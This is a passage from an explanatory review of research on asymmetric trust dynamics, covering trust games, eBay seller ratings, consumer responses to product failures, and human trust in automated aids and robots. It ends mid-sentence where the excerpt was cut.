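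Players with no special information about their partner kept their investment level when the partner returned an estimated 42% or so of the multiplied money. If the experimenter triples each investment, the investor breaks even when the partner returns one-third. A return of 40% gives the investor a 20% profit, yet investment still declines slightly. Perhaps players expect an even split and see anything less as unfair. In games between two live people, investors also tend to invest less in the last rounds, when they no longer need to encourage the other player.

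The analysis doesn't yield an asymmetry ratio because it fits a single straight line to all partners, so an extra ten points of return is assumed to have the same effect whether the partner is stingy or generous. A different analysis could test whether the slope is steeper below the point where trust stays level than above it.

Players learned less from a partner's behavior when the partner had a bad reputation. In 13 of the studies, experimenters varied what players knew about a partner's morality or earlier trustworthiness. After negative information, the amount the partner actually returned affected players' investments only about a third as much as it did without that information. Players were slower to reward a supposedly bad partner who behaved well, but they also reduced their investment less when such a partner behaved badly, probably because they had expected it and were already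 investing little. This difference in learning disappeared when Duncan and colleagues included all types of prior information from all 68 studies.

They describe the results from learning models as mixed. They mention a 2010 study by Luke Chang and colleagues, in which first judgements of trustworthiness and later experience together determined how much people trusted a partner. The pooled studies also showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published. This could exaggerate the effects but is unlikely to explain the main result, since it would be very surprising if players ignored how much money they got back.

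### When one partner's behaviour affects trust in another

*Learning to Distrust*, by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, reports 21 studies of whether people trust someone new after another person has honoured or betrayed their trust. The studies had nearly 12,000 participants and were published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. Ten were online games in which paired participants exchanged cash and later made trust decisions with different partners, according to *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at Roberts's university. In the other eleven, participants read about everyday situations, such as asking a co-worker to keep a secret or lending something to a neighbour. They learned whether the person had honoured their trust, then rated how likely they were to trust somebody else in a similar situation.

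A single experience was enough to change trust in either direction, but a bad experience raised distrust about twice as much as a good one raised trust. The effect was especially strong when participants had trusted someone who then exploited them.

Roberts gives two reasons. Being exploited feels bad, and people want to avoid feeling that way again. People also treat a partner as an example of a group, so a driver who doesn't turn up lowers their opinion of drivers in general. The second reason could produce an asymmetry without any negativity bias. Under the learning-rate rule with equal rates for betrayal and kindness, someone who expects two-thirds of strangers to be trustworthy would lose twice as much trust after a betrayal as they would gain after a kindness.

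This explanation of the doubling depends on what participants expected. In the $5 experiments that Dunning and colleagues describe, people thought 45% or 59% of strangers would return their money. With those expectations, equal learning rates would give ratios of only 0.8 and 1.4. If Roberts's participants were similarly pessimistic, bad experiences must have had extra weight, whether because they hurt more or because they seemed more revealing.

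Participants reacted differently to algorithms. Their trust didn't fall after playing with one, even if it had kept all their money. Roberts thinks people don't experience these games as social and so don't lump AI agents together. The games tested how an experience with one partner affects trust in another, so this result doesn't show that people would keep trusting an algorithm that had repeatedly taken their money. But it suggests that a ratio estimated from betrayals by people can't simply be reused for machines.

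In *Determinants of Trust*, Schwerter and Zimmermann (2019) separated the effect of how another person treated participants from the effect of the money they received. In one condition, each participant and a partner typed ten long strings of letters and numbers, earning €10 for the pair. The partner then either split the money equally or kept it all. Participants in a second condition worked alone, and a random device decided whether they received €5 or nothing. Everyone then played a trust game with someone new.

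After a good social experience, participants entrusted more than twice as much money as after a bad one. When the random device had decided their pay, good and bad luck had no such effect, so being €5 richer or in a better mood can't explain the difference.

The design also rules out the rational explanation that being cheated taught participants how common selfishness was. Before the trust game, participants learned that exactly half of the people in the other role had shared, so those who were cheated knew as much about this as those who were treated fairly. The cheated participants still became more pessimistic about others, seemingly because they relied on the experience that came most easily to mind.

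Schwerter and Zimmermann's "more than twice" is easy to confuse with Roberts's "about twice". Schwerter and Zimmermann's figure compares trust after a good experience with trust after a bad one, and their experiment had no group with a neutral experience. If participants would normally have entrusted €3, a rise to €4.20 and a fall to €1.80 would be equal in size, although the first amount is more than twice the second. The experiment demonstrates that social experiences affect trust, but not that bad ones affect it more than good ones.

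In *Trust and Learning*, Bellucci and Dreher report that Chang and colleagues found another difference between people and machines. When a partner and a slot machine had the same odds of returning money, players preferred the partner if the odds were high and the slot machine if they were low. Other people's intentions seemed to strengthen both favorable and unfavorable reactions. This explanation fits Roberts's result for algorithms but doesn't require bad intentions to count more than good ones.

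How long a bad experience affects trust in other people depends on whether a person keeps dealing with them. Players in Pärnamets and colleagues' experiment first learned that people in shirts of one colour shared 75% of the time and people in another colour only 25%. In the first round with a new partner, 89% trusted a member of the better group and 66% a member of the worse group. Over 12 rounds the difference almost vanished for reliable partners, whom players trusted in 72% of rounds if they came from the worse group and 78% if they came from the better one. But players had to meet each partner 12 times and could see how a partner behaved whenever they chose to invest, whereas a traveller who has one bad rental can avoid that type of rental for good.

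The learning-rate rule also implies that surprising experiences should change general trust most. Paxton and Glanville exposed people to a high-trust or low-trust setting and found that trust changed more in those whose earlier trust didn't match the setting. Trust may also carry over to different kinds of interaction. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, describe how people play a game differently after a repeated prisoner's dilemma, probably because of the mutual trust they built in the earlier game.

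### Deception, timing and repair

Whether trust recovers depends on what the partner did as well as on how much money the player lost. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) tested this with a repeated trust game in which the partner first behaved badly and then became reliable. Trust recovered after a consistent series of good actions, and it recovered faster if the partner promised to change. But if the partner had also deceived the player, trust did not fully recover during the experiment, even after a promise, an apology and the same good actions.

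Diagnosticity could explain this difference. A partner who keeps the money may have been greedy only once, but one who also lied has shown that their messages are unreliable. A later promise carries little information, because a dishonest partner would make it too. The player has to judge the partner on actions alone, and might suspect that the good actions are another trick. A model that records only how much money each partner returned would not capture this effect of the lie.

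Robert Lount and colleagues (2008) examined the timing of a breach in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The partner defected at the start, after five rounds, after ten rounds or not at all. An early breach did the most lasting damage. After a later one, cooperation recovered fairly soon, though some distrust returned at the end of the game.

The simple learning rule predicts nearly the opposite. With a learning rate of 0.2 for all events, an immediate breach lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.4, and ten good rounds then raise it to 0.94. If the ten good rounds come first, trust reaches 0.95 before the breach cuts it to 0.76. The later breach causes the larger fall and leaves the player with less trust at the end. If each type of partner defects with a fixed probability, Bayes' rule doesn't explain the result either, because the same events lead to the same belief in any order.

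People seem to interpret a partner's first defection differently depending on when it happens. After ten cooperative rounds, a player may think that the partner made a mistake or got greedy for a moment, but at the start the player has no record of cooperation to suggest this. An early defection can also provoke retaliation. If both players then expect the worst, each will confirm the other's fears, and a single defection may reduce cooperation far more than its direct effect on trust would.

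Men and women may also react differently to a violation. Haselhuhn, Kennedy and Kray (2015), in *Gender differences in trust dynamics*, found that women trusted more than men after a violation. Among the 68 pooled studies, however, studies with more female participants did not show more or less learning. Comparing whole studies is a crude way to detect a gender difference, so both results may be right.

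### Lenient players

People are often patient with partners who let them down. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had people play a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the computer sometimes changed a player's intended move. In the noisiest version, it did this one time in eight. Players knew this could happen but couldn't tell whether a particular defection was deliberate.

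In games where cooperation could be profitable, successful players were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate after a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to cooperate again after punishing a partner. Fudenberg and colleagues summed this up as "slow to anger and fast to forgive".

Patience is valuable when players sometimes defect by mistake. A partner who always intends to cooperate has about a 74% chance of defecting by accident at least once in ten rounds, so a player who never forgave a defection would lose about three out of four such partners in that time. The benefit of patience depends on the partners, because where cooperation couldn't be sustained, a lenient player would mostly give others more chances to take advantage.

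Li and colleagues found similar patience in a game without this kind of noise. When the reliable partner began to share only half the time, neither adults nor adolescents significantly reduced their investment. When the unreliable partner improved to the same level, adults increased their investment by 14 percentage points and adolescents by 16. Players had more room to increase their investment with the unreliable partner because they had been investing less, but they also had plenty of room to reduce their investment with the reliable one.

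Experiments on moral character produced much the same pattern. In 2018, Jenifer Siegel and colleagues had participants predict and judge the choices of two strangers who could earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. One stranger demanded much more money per shock than the other. Participants were less certain of their beliefs about the worse stranger, who accepted less money, and changed those beliefs more readily with new evidence. Bellucci and Dreher describe how participants revised their impressions of bad players more than those of good players when the players' behaviour later changed.

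Bellucci and Park found a similar result with advice. In their experiment, advisers could choose whether to tell the truth. Some gained a reputation for honesty and others for dishonesty, and then each group began to behave more like the other. Participants came to trust the formerly dishonest advisers more but didn't change how they treated the formerly honest ones. In a learning model, dishonesty carried no more weight than honesty overall. A good reputation was harder to lose than a bad one in this experiment, contrary to what people had told Rothbart and Park about traits.

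The type of evidence might explain the contradiction. Li and colleagues note that studies of impressions often describe extreme acts, such as theft or violence, which are rare and strong evidence of a person's character. Failing to share a few dollars in one round of a game is common and reveals little about a person. Participants in the adviser experiment also began with very high trust, and Bellucci and Dreher note that impressions that form easily, good or bad, tend to be hard to lose.

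In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning* (Nitschke, Mikus and colleagues, 2026), 168 people played with a generous partner and a selfish one, who swapped behaviour after 17 rounds each. People who had experienced more severe stress in their lives expected less from partners at the start and had more volatile beliefs about them. They also invested less with the selfish partner, but no less with the generous one.

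Nitschke and colleagues call part of this pattern a negativity bias, by which they mean a lower expectation of repayment throughout the game, not a greater weight on bad events. Stress had a modest correlation with that expectation (−0.28) and accounted for about 8% of the variation in it. Because they measured stress and trust only once, they can't tell whether stress changed people's expectations.

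### How a sharp fall in trust can go with lenient behaviour

A player can lose a lot of trust in a partner after a betrayal and still have good reason to keep investing. The Chinese players rated the reliable partner 1.46 points lower after that partner got worse, but invested about as often as before.

As an invented example, suppose that in the 10-point game good partners share 90% of the time and poor ones 40%, and the player is 80% sure that the partner is good. The chance that the partner shares is then also 80%. By Bayes' rule, this chance rises to 85% if the partner shares and falls to 60% if the partner keeps the points, so the fall is four times the rise. Even after the fall, investing brings an expected 12 points, compared with 10 for not investing, so the player invests again. After a second betrayal in a row, the chance of sharing drops to 45% and the expected return to 9 points,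 so the player stops.

This player would seem lenient from their choices alone, because they ignored the first betrayal, but trust ratings taken after each round would show a strong asymmetry. Players who expect many more rounds may have reason to be even more patient, because another investment could reveal that the partner is good. Roberts's participants had less reason for patience because they were deciding about a new person, with no existing relationship to save.

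When beliefs are volatile, trust can also fall sharply and recover quickly. Suppose a player's trust is 0.8 and normally moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, where a good round counts as 1 and a betrayal as 0. A good round then adds 0.02. A betrayal makes the player unsure about the partner, which raises the learning rate to 0.4 for that round and the next few. Trust falls by 0.32, 16 times the usual gain, but two good rounds bring it back above 0.8. If the rate had returned to a tenth right after the betrayal, recovery would have taken about nine good rounds. A modeller therefore cannot predict how quickly trust will recover from the size of the fall alone.

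## Seller ratings, product failures and consumer experiments

Players in a repeated game get to know a partner over many rounds, but an eBay buyer usually deals with a seller once and has to rely on earlier buyers' reports. Auction records therefore measure the effect of reputation rather than personal experience, but they show what people pay with their own money after reading good and bad reports. Studies of shops, airlines and brands come closer to trust in a familiar partner, although many measure satisfaction or sales rather than trust.

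### How researchers put a price on a rating

In the early 2000s, an eBay buyer could rate a completed sale as positive, neutral or negative. Each auction page displayed the seller's net score, the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. Buyers had to click on the score to see the two counts separately.

Researchers estimate the value of a rating with regression, a statistical method that finds the weights, or coefficients, that best predict price from several features of an auction at once. A typical equation is

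ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(1 + positive ratings) − *c* × ln(1 + negative ratings) + other features.

The other features might include the item's book value and whether the listing had a photo. The logarithms reflect the idea that a buyer learns more from a seller's tenth positive rating than from the four-hundredth.

Dividing *c* by *b* does not give the asymmetry ratio, because the effect of one more rating also depends on how many of that kind the seller already has. Suppose both coefficients are 0.02 and a seller has 99 positive ratings and no negative ones. One more positive rating raises the expected price by 0.02%, while a first negative rating lowers it by 1.4%, about 70 times as much. The model adds 1 to each count, so the first negative rating doubles the negative count from 1 to 2, while the extra positive rating raises the positive count by only 1%. If the seller had nine ratings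 of each kind, one more of either would change the price by the same percentage.

*Pennies from eBay* (Reiley, Bryan and colleagues, 2007) analysed auctions of 461 collectible one-cent coins and found that negative ratings affected the price much more than positive ones. According to *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2002), an earlier version of the coin study found that a third negative rating cut the price by 11%, or about $19 for an average coin, and that positive ratings had no detectable effect.

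Other researchers got different results. Resnick and colleagues reviewed twelve early studies covering goods from dolls to electric guitars. The table groups the studies by their findings on price.

| Finding about price | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Positive ratings raised it and negative ratings lowered it | 3 |
| Only negative ratings had an effect | 2 |
| Only positive ratings had an effect | 2 |
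| A higher net score raised it | 2 |
| No clear effect | 3 |

In two of the three studies that found no clear effect on price, ratings still affected whether an item sold. One of the studies in which only negative ratings mattered found this pattern only for used goods.

The studies probably disagree partly because of what they left out. Sellers who make many sales collect more positive and negative ratings, and they also learn to write better descriptions. If a researcher counts only negative ratings, those ratings may seem to raise prices because the sellers who have them are the experienced ones.

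Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens later pooled estimates from more than a hundred studies of online markets. Sellers with better reputations sold more and charged more, though the average effects were small. In an update with 406 estimates, positive ratings had larger average effects than negative ones. Negative ratings had no reliable effect on the number of items sold, or on price when studies measured it relative to a reference such as book value.

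The pooled effects are correlations, so this result isn't necessarily evidence against the asymmetry. As with pleasing and displeasing acts in marriages, the correlations depend on how much each kind of event varies as well as on its weight. Sellers differ far more in positive ratings than in negative ones, so positive ratings can correlate more strongly with price even if each negative rating carries more weight. The meta-analysis therefore can't provide an asymmetry ratio, and it doesn't contradict the coin study.

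The effects also varied between studies far more than chance would produce. A good reputation increased sales more in China than in the United States, and raised prices more for new goods than for used ones. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected reputation to matter most when buyers couldn't be sure of an item's condition.

### Why a rare negative rating should count for more

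An earlier study by Resnick and Zeckhauser found that only about 1% of the ratings eBay sellers received were negative. Resnick and colleagues conclude that a negative rating should affect a seller's reputation much more than a positive one, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference.

Suppose that 0.5% of a good seller's ratings are negative and 5% of a poor seller's are. A negative rating divides the odds that the seller is good by 10, while a positive rating multiplies them by 0.995 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. In log-odds, a negative rating counts about fifty times as much as a positive one, so it takes about fifty positive ratings to offset one negative rating. If a regression on this market showed that buyers gave a negative rating thirty times the weight of a positive one, they would be giving negative ratings too little weight.

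Rarity alone doesn't justify giving a negative rating this much weight. If one buyer in a hundred complains no matter how the seller behaves, good and poor sellers receive complaints at the same rate, so a complaint doesn't help buyers tell them apart. To find out whether buyers overreact, a researcher would have to compare the price drop after a negative rating with how well such ratings predict trouble in later sales. Neither the coin study nor the meta-analysis made that comparison.

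The ratings give a distorted picture of how sales went, because only about half of buyers left one. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) uses eBay's own data to study which buyers leave ratings. When a seller has a good record, a negative rating makes later buyers more likely to leave ratings, especially if their own experience was bad.

Complaints can therefore multiply while the seller's conduct stays the same. Suppose a seller disappoints 2% of buyers. Before the first negative rating, one in five disappointed buyers leaves one, and afterwards half do. The rate of negative ratings then rises from 0.4% to 1% of sales. Someone who treats each complaint as independent evidence will wrongly conclude that the seller has got worse.

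### Sales after the first complaint

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time instead of comparing different sellers at one moment. On average, sales grew by 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Over ten weeks at these rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would rise to about 163 without a negative rating, or fall to about 43 after receiving one.

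The study gives the effect of one bad event but not of one comparable good event, so it would be a mistake to divide 8 by 5 and report an asymmetry ratio of 1.6. The 5% growth came from a whole week of business, which could include many positive ratings or none, along with growth unrelated to ratings.

Later negative ratings did much less damage than the first. The learning-rate rule predicts some decline in damage, since each fall leaves less trust to lose. The damage may also shrink because the buyers who care most about complaints have already gone elsewhere. A model that subtracts the same amount of trust for every violation would not reproduce this pattern.

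Sellers may also cause some of the fall in sales themselves. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. A seller who has decided to quit may list fewer items and pack them carelessly. Sales would then fall after a complaint even if buyers never read it.

Later complaints arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers may have made less effort once they had lost a perfect record, but the change in rating behaviour that Hui and colleagues describe would also make complaints arrive faster.

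### A controlled experiment with postcards

Resnick and colleagues had one dealer sell under several names to separate the effect of reputation from that of skill. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards on eBay, had a net score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. The researchers randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established name and the other to one of seven new names. The descriptions contained the same information, and he gave all buyers the same service. The researchers dropped two pairs because he had listed the two lots in each at different starting prices.

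The lots sold 63% of the time under the established name and 56% of the time under the new ones. If an unsold lot is valued at half its starting price, as the dealer estimated, the lots brought in 7.6% more under the established name. The premium was 8.1% in the version published in 2006, according to Ignat, Dang and Shalin's *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (2019).

This is strong evidence that reputation itself has value, but the premium doesn't directly measure trust. Suppose a buyer values a set of postcards at $12.50 and can get it from a new seller for $10. If the new seller has a 2% chance of taking the money and sending nothing, the buyer's expected gain is 0.98 × $12.50 − $10 = $2.25. The buyer would gain as much by paying $10.25 to a seller who never fails, a premium of 2.5%. A premium of about 7.5% would require a 6% risk.

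Resnick and colleagues make a similar calculation. They estimate from earlier eBay data that a seller with no ratings had about a 2% chance of getting a negative or neutral rating on the next sale. So either buyers overestimated the risk or they valued the postcards at far more than they paid. The same distrust would produce a larger premium for goods that buyers value more relative to their price.

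The second stage of the experiment tested negative ratings. The researchers bought items from three of the new names and left one or two complaints for each, saying that the item was not as described or was in worse condition than advertised. The dealer then offered 35 more matched pairs of lots under new names with and without complaints. The names without complaints sold 46% of their lots, compared with 40% for the others. But within pairs, the name without complaints earned more in nine cases, less in eleven and the same in fifteen. The researchers found no sign that the complaints lowered prices.

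A sample of 35 pairs is too small to show that complaints don't matter. If revenue varied as much between matched lots as it had in the first stage, the margin of error would be nearly 20%, so the experiment could easily have missed an 11% fall like the one in the coin study. The complaints were also short and came from accounts with no ratings. One name received two complaints within a minute, which may have looked suspicious.

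Resnick and colleagues think the main reason is that most buyers never clicked on the score. A seller with 12 positive ratings and one complaint had a net score of 11, the same as a seller with 11 positive ratings and no complaints. For buyers who looked only at this number, a complaint cancelled one positive rating, however much weight they would have given it if they had known about it. How much a bad event lowers a reputation therefore depends partly on how the market displays it.

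*The Effect of eBay Seller Reputation on Prices*, by Highfill, O'Brien and Gretz, found that complaints did count against a seller with a new name. It used data from a seller of muscle car parts who had abruptly changed names on eBay. After the change, positive ratings raised the final price, and neutral and negative ratings lowered it. This avoids one weakness of comparisons between sellers, because the seller's skill presumably stayed the same. However, the data came from a single business, and its goods differed from postcards in price and in what could go wrong with them.

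### Distrust that spreads to other sellers

Comparing sellers within a market can also miss some of the harm from a bad sale. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, argue that buyers draw conclusions about eBay as a whole from single transactions, so one careless seller reduces other sellers' business. If a buyer who receives a broken lamp never uses eBay again, every seller there loses that customer, including those with perfect records. A regression that compares sellers with and without complaints won't measure this loss, because it affects both groups.

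The same problem applies to good experiences, which may make a buyer more willing to try other sellers. A comparison between sellers therefore underestimates both effects, and the error could raise or lower the ratio between them. Roberts, Levine and Risen's games suggest that bad experiences spread further than good ones, but the games had no well-known marketplace that offered refunds.

In consumer experiments, Peter Darke, Laurence Ashworth and Kelley Main (2010) found that after a product failed to live up to its promises, people became suspicious of later marketing claims, including those from unrelated companies. The researchers measured distrust itself, which makes their work more relevant here than most studies of price. To calculate a ratio of negative to positive effects, one would also need to know how much a product that exceeded its promises by the same amount raised trust in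 other companies.

### Good and bad service

The best-known study of asymmetric effects on trust among customers who know a business well is *Consumer Trust, Value, and Loyalty in Relational Exchanges* (Sirdeshmukh, Singh and Sabol, 2001), a working paper that became a journal article the next year. The researchers surveyed people in a large Midwestern city about a clothing store or airline they used regularly, and received 246 usable replies about stores and 113 about airlines.

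Customers rated how much they trusted the employees they dealt with and the company's management. They also rated three kinds of conduct: competence, benevolence and problem solving. Benevolence means putting the customer's interests first, even when that is somewhat worse for the business. The researchers then estimated how strongly trust depended on conduct, separately for customers who gave below-average and above-average ratings. The results for employees were the same for stores and airlines.

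| Employees' conduct | Effect on trust below average | Effect on trust above average | Below ÷ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.43 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| Competence | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Solving problems | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.4 |

Low benevolence reduced trust more than high benevolence increased it, while competence showed no such asymmetry. For problem-solving, good performance had the larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so this reversal is uncertain. For trust in management, none of the asymmetries was significant.

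The result for benevolence also needs caution, because the researchers estimated seven asymmetries across employees and management and only this one was significant at the 5% level. If there were no real asymmetries and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 30%.

Customers' expectations could explain why the three kinds of conduct differ. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that customers may expect employees to look after them, so selfish conduct stands out. In a trade where people expect selfishness, such as car sales, a helpful employee might stand out instead. Similarly, a passenger may not expect a flight attendant to help contact someone on the ground, and so may be especially grateful for it.

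The ratios in the table compare different customers, so they don't show how much one customer's trust changes after a good or bad visit. "Below average" is also relative to other customers, so if the average rating for benevolence is 8 out of 10, someone who gives a 7 counts as having had a negative experience even if nothing bad happened. And because the survey measured everything at once, customers who already trusted a store may have rated its employees higher for that reason.

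Studies of customer satisfaction contain similar reversals. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues cite work by Mittal, Ross and Baldasare on car owners, in which a roomier interior than expected affected satisfaction about three times as strongly as a more cramped one (0.49 against 0.17). A modeller who relied on that feature alone would give good events about three times the weight of bad ones.

In a 1976 study of clothing, Swan and Combs distinguished features that people expect to work, such as durability, from expressive ones, such as style and colour. As they had predicted, poor durability made people dissatisfied, but poor styling generally did not. People give a shirt little credit for not falling apart but can give it a lot for being unusually attractive. So whether the bad or the good event counts for more may depend on which feature a researcher asks about.

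Greater trust doesn't always bring customers back. In the survey of stores and airlines, loyalty meant customers' intentions to return and to recommend the business, and the share of their spending they gave it. Once the analysis accounted for how good a deal customers thought they were getting, trust in employees had almost no remaining connection with loyalty (0.04), and trust in management had a moderate one (0.22). Perceived value had the strongest connection (0.40). A store could lose much of its customers' trust in its staff and still keep their business by offering good value, so repeat purchases can hide a fall in trust.

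### Committed customers and brand personality

In experiments by Rohini Ahluwalia, Robert Burnkrant and Rao Unnava (2000), people with little commitment to a brand found negative publicity about it more informative than positive publicity, and changed their attitudes accordingly. Highly committed people argued against the negative information, and their attitudes changed less. An asymmetry ratio estimated from one group would therefore be wrong for the other. The experiments measured attitude to the brand, which includes liking as well as trust.

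In 2002, Ahluwalia questioned whether the negativity effect is as common among consumers as marketing researchers believed. Many experiments had asked people to form an accurate impression of a product they had no previous feelings about. In ordinary life, shoppers often have a favourite brand and want to keep thinking well of it. The effect may still occur with unfamiliar products, but this criticism is a good reason not to apply the results of those experiments to long-standing customers.

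A history of good service may offer similar protection. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Tax, Brown and Chandrashekaran of customers who had complained to a bank, telephone company or other service business. Dissatisfaction with how the business handled the complaint was closely related to lower trust, but good earlier experiences weakened this relationship. The result agrees with the diary study of newlyweds, in which shared good moments seemed to soften the effect of a partner's bad behaviour. It conflicts with the learning-rate rule for the same reason.

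The protection doesn't extend to every well-liked brand. Jennifer Aaker, Susan Fournier and Adam Brasel (2004) set up an online photography service and had people use it for two months. Half saw a version with a sincere, caring personality, and the rest saw an exciting, irreverent one. The service then mishandled the photo albums of some participants in each group.

Without the mishap, people's relationships with the sincere brand grew stronger over time, while those with the exciting brand faded. After the mishap, relationships with the sincere brand suffered, but those with the exciting brand showed signs of reviving. People judged the two brands' quality as partners differently after the same event, which helped explain the difference. A caring brand that loses someone's photos has failed to provide the care it promised. Users of the exciting brand had expected less care, so its response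 to the mistake may have exceeded their expectations.

The outcome was relationship strength, which is broader than trust. The same bad event had a negative effect for one brand and a positive one for the other, so no single ratio can describe this result.

### Recalls and contaminated products

Sales records can show what happens when a failure is far more serious than a lost photo album. In 1996, Kraft had to recall peanut butter in Australia after an outbreak of salmonella poisoning. Harald van Heerde, Kristiaan Helsen and Marnik Dekimpe (2007) compared sales before and after the crisis and found four kinds of damage:

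- The affected brand's basic level of sales fell.
- Its own price cuts and advertising had less effect on its sales.
- Rivals' marketing took customers from it more easily.
- Its marketing became less able to take customers from rivals.

The second kind of damage matters most for a model of trust. If people pay less attention to a company's efforts after a violation, recovery will be slow even if the original fall in trust was moderate. To represent this, a model needs a learning rate for good events that falls after a serious violation, rather than a fixed one. However, sales respond to marketing for many reasons besides trust. For example, customers might ignore a discount because they have become used to another brand.

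The recall itself can create such habits. Suppose a brand sells 100 jars a week before a crisis and 70 a week after it returns to the shelves. Some of the lost buyers may fear another contamination. Others may have tried a rival brand while the shelves were empty and liked it. Only the first group shows a loss of trust, but the sales figures combine the two.

Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2013) studied dozens of product-harm crises involving everyday goods in Britain and the Netherlands, again measuring what people bought. How well advertising and price changes worked after a crisis depended on how much bad publicity there had been and whether the company had to accept blame, so a single recovery rate would not fit all the crises. Neither study measured a good event of comparable size, so neither provides an asymmetry ratio.

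### When a failure leaves customers happier

A business sometimes handles a failure so well that customers end up more satisfied than if nothing had gone wrong. Marketing researchers call this the service recovery paradox. For example, a hotel might lose a guest's reservation, apologise and give the guest a suite for the price of a single room. The guest may leave happier than someone who got the single room as planned.

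Celso de Matos, Jorge Henrique and Carlos Rossi (2007) did a meta-analysis of studies of the service recovery paradox. On average, customers who received an excellent recovery were more satisfied than customers who had experienced no failure. But they were no more likely to say they would return or recommend the business, and their image of the company was no better. Customers may be pleased with how a company fixed a failure and still doubt that it will be reliable next time.

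Even the result for satisfaction does not show that a failure helps. The hotel lost the guest's reservation and then provided a free suite, which may have raised satisfaction more than the mistake lowered it. If the failure lowers satisfaction by 20 points and the upgrade raises it by 25, the guest finishes 5 points higher, but the upgrade alone would have added all 25. To measure the effect of the failure, researchers need a comparison group of customers who receive the same upgrade when nothing has gone wrong.

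## Experiments on how people's trust in machines changes after success and failure

In the standard experiment, a person does the same task dozens of times with help from an automated aid or a robot, which the experimenter makes fail on chosen trials. After each trial, the person learns whether the machine was right and rates how much they trust it, often on a slider from 0 to 100. The change from one rating to the next shows how far trust fell after a failure or rose after a success.

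In some of these experiments, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. But this ratio depends on how reliable the machine is and how much people trusted it beforehand, and a minority of distrustful participants can account for most of the asymmetry in a group average.

### Early experiments

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, controlling two pumps and a heater by hand or leaving them to the automation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose mildly while the pumps worked and fell steeply after each of two faults. Twenty years later, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch also saw a sharp decline in trust after one or two failures among 20 successes.

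The faults in these experiments were rare as well as bad, so the steep falls in trust could come from a negativity bias or from a reasonable response to the evidence.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with "algorithm appreciation", the tendency to rely on computers too much, which Logg and colleagues reported in 2019. Neither finding gives an asymmetry ratio, because a choice to use or reject an algorithm doesn't show how much trust changed.

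### Changes from one trial to the next

Yang and colleagues measured these changes with a memory test. Each of 75 people looked at 150 pictures and then saw 40 pairs of one familiar and one new picture. For each pair, they picked the picture they remembered, saw which one an automated aid recommended, and made a final choice. Then they learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

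| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The fairest comparisons hold the person's own answers constant and change only whether the aid's advice is right or wrong. Trust fell after wrong advice by 2.6 times as much as it rose after right advice when the person was wrong in both cases, and by 3.1 times as much when the person was right in both. These ratios, which come from real changes in trust, are close to the three-to-one ratio in many models.

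These results don't show that people learn three times as fast from failures, however. By the end, average trust was 57 out of 100 in the group whose aid was 70% reliable, 74 in the middle group and 82 in the 90% group. At a trust level of 0.74, the learning-rate rule makes the fall in trust after a failure 2.8 times the rise after a success, even if people learn equally fast from both. The rule also implies that this ratio should be much higher in the 90% group than in the 70% group. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, but with about 25 people in each group, they could have missed one.

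Failures also told participants more about an aid's reliability than successes did. Suppose a participant is trying to tell whether they have the 90% aid or the 70% aid. A success multiplies the odds that it is the better aid by 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.3, and a failure divides them by 0.30 ÷ 0.10, or 3. In log-odds, a failure counts 4.4 times as much as a success. By that standard, participants gave failures too little weight.

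The starting level of trust matters when comparing gains with losses. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment with a construction robot in which average trust was 65.3 before people worked with the robot. It rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered material successfully and showed a happy face, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. The fall of 19.5 was 1.7 times the rise of 11.2. But the success closed 32% of the gap between 65.3 and 100, while the failure removed 25% of the trust people had by then. Under the learning-rate rule, these participants therefore learned slightly faster from the success.

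After the robot apologised with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. Explanations may help too. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), after a robot broke people's trust, it recovered almost completely among those who received an explanation (7.89) but only partly among the others (6.21).

### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that gives success and failure separate weights. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. One can think of *α* as the person's stock of good experience and *β* as their stock of bad experience. The model works as follows:

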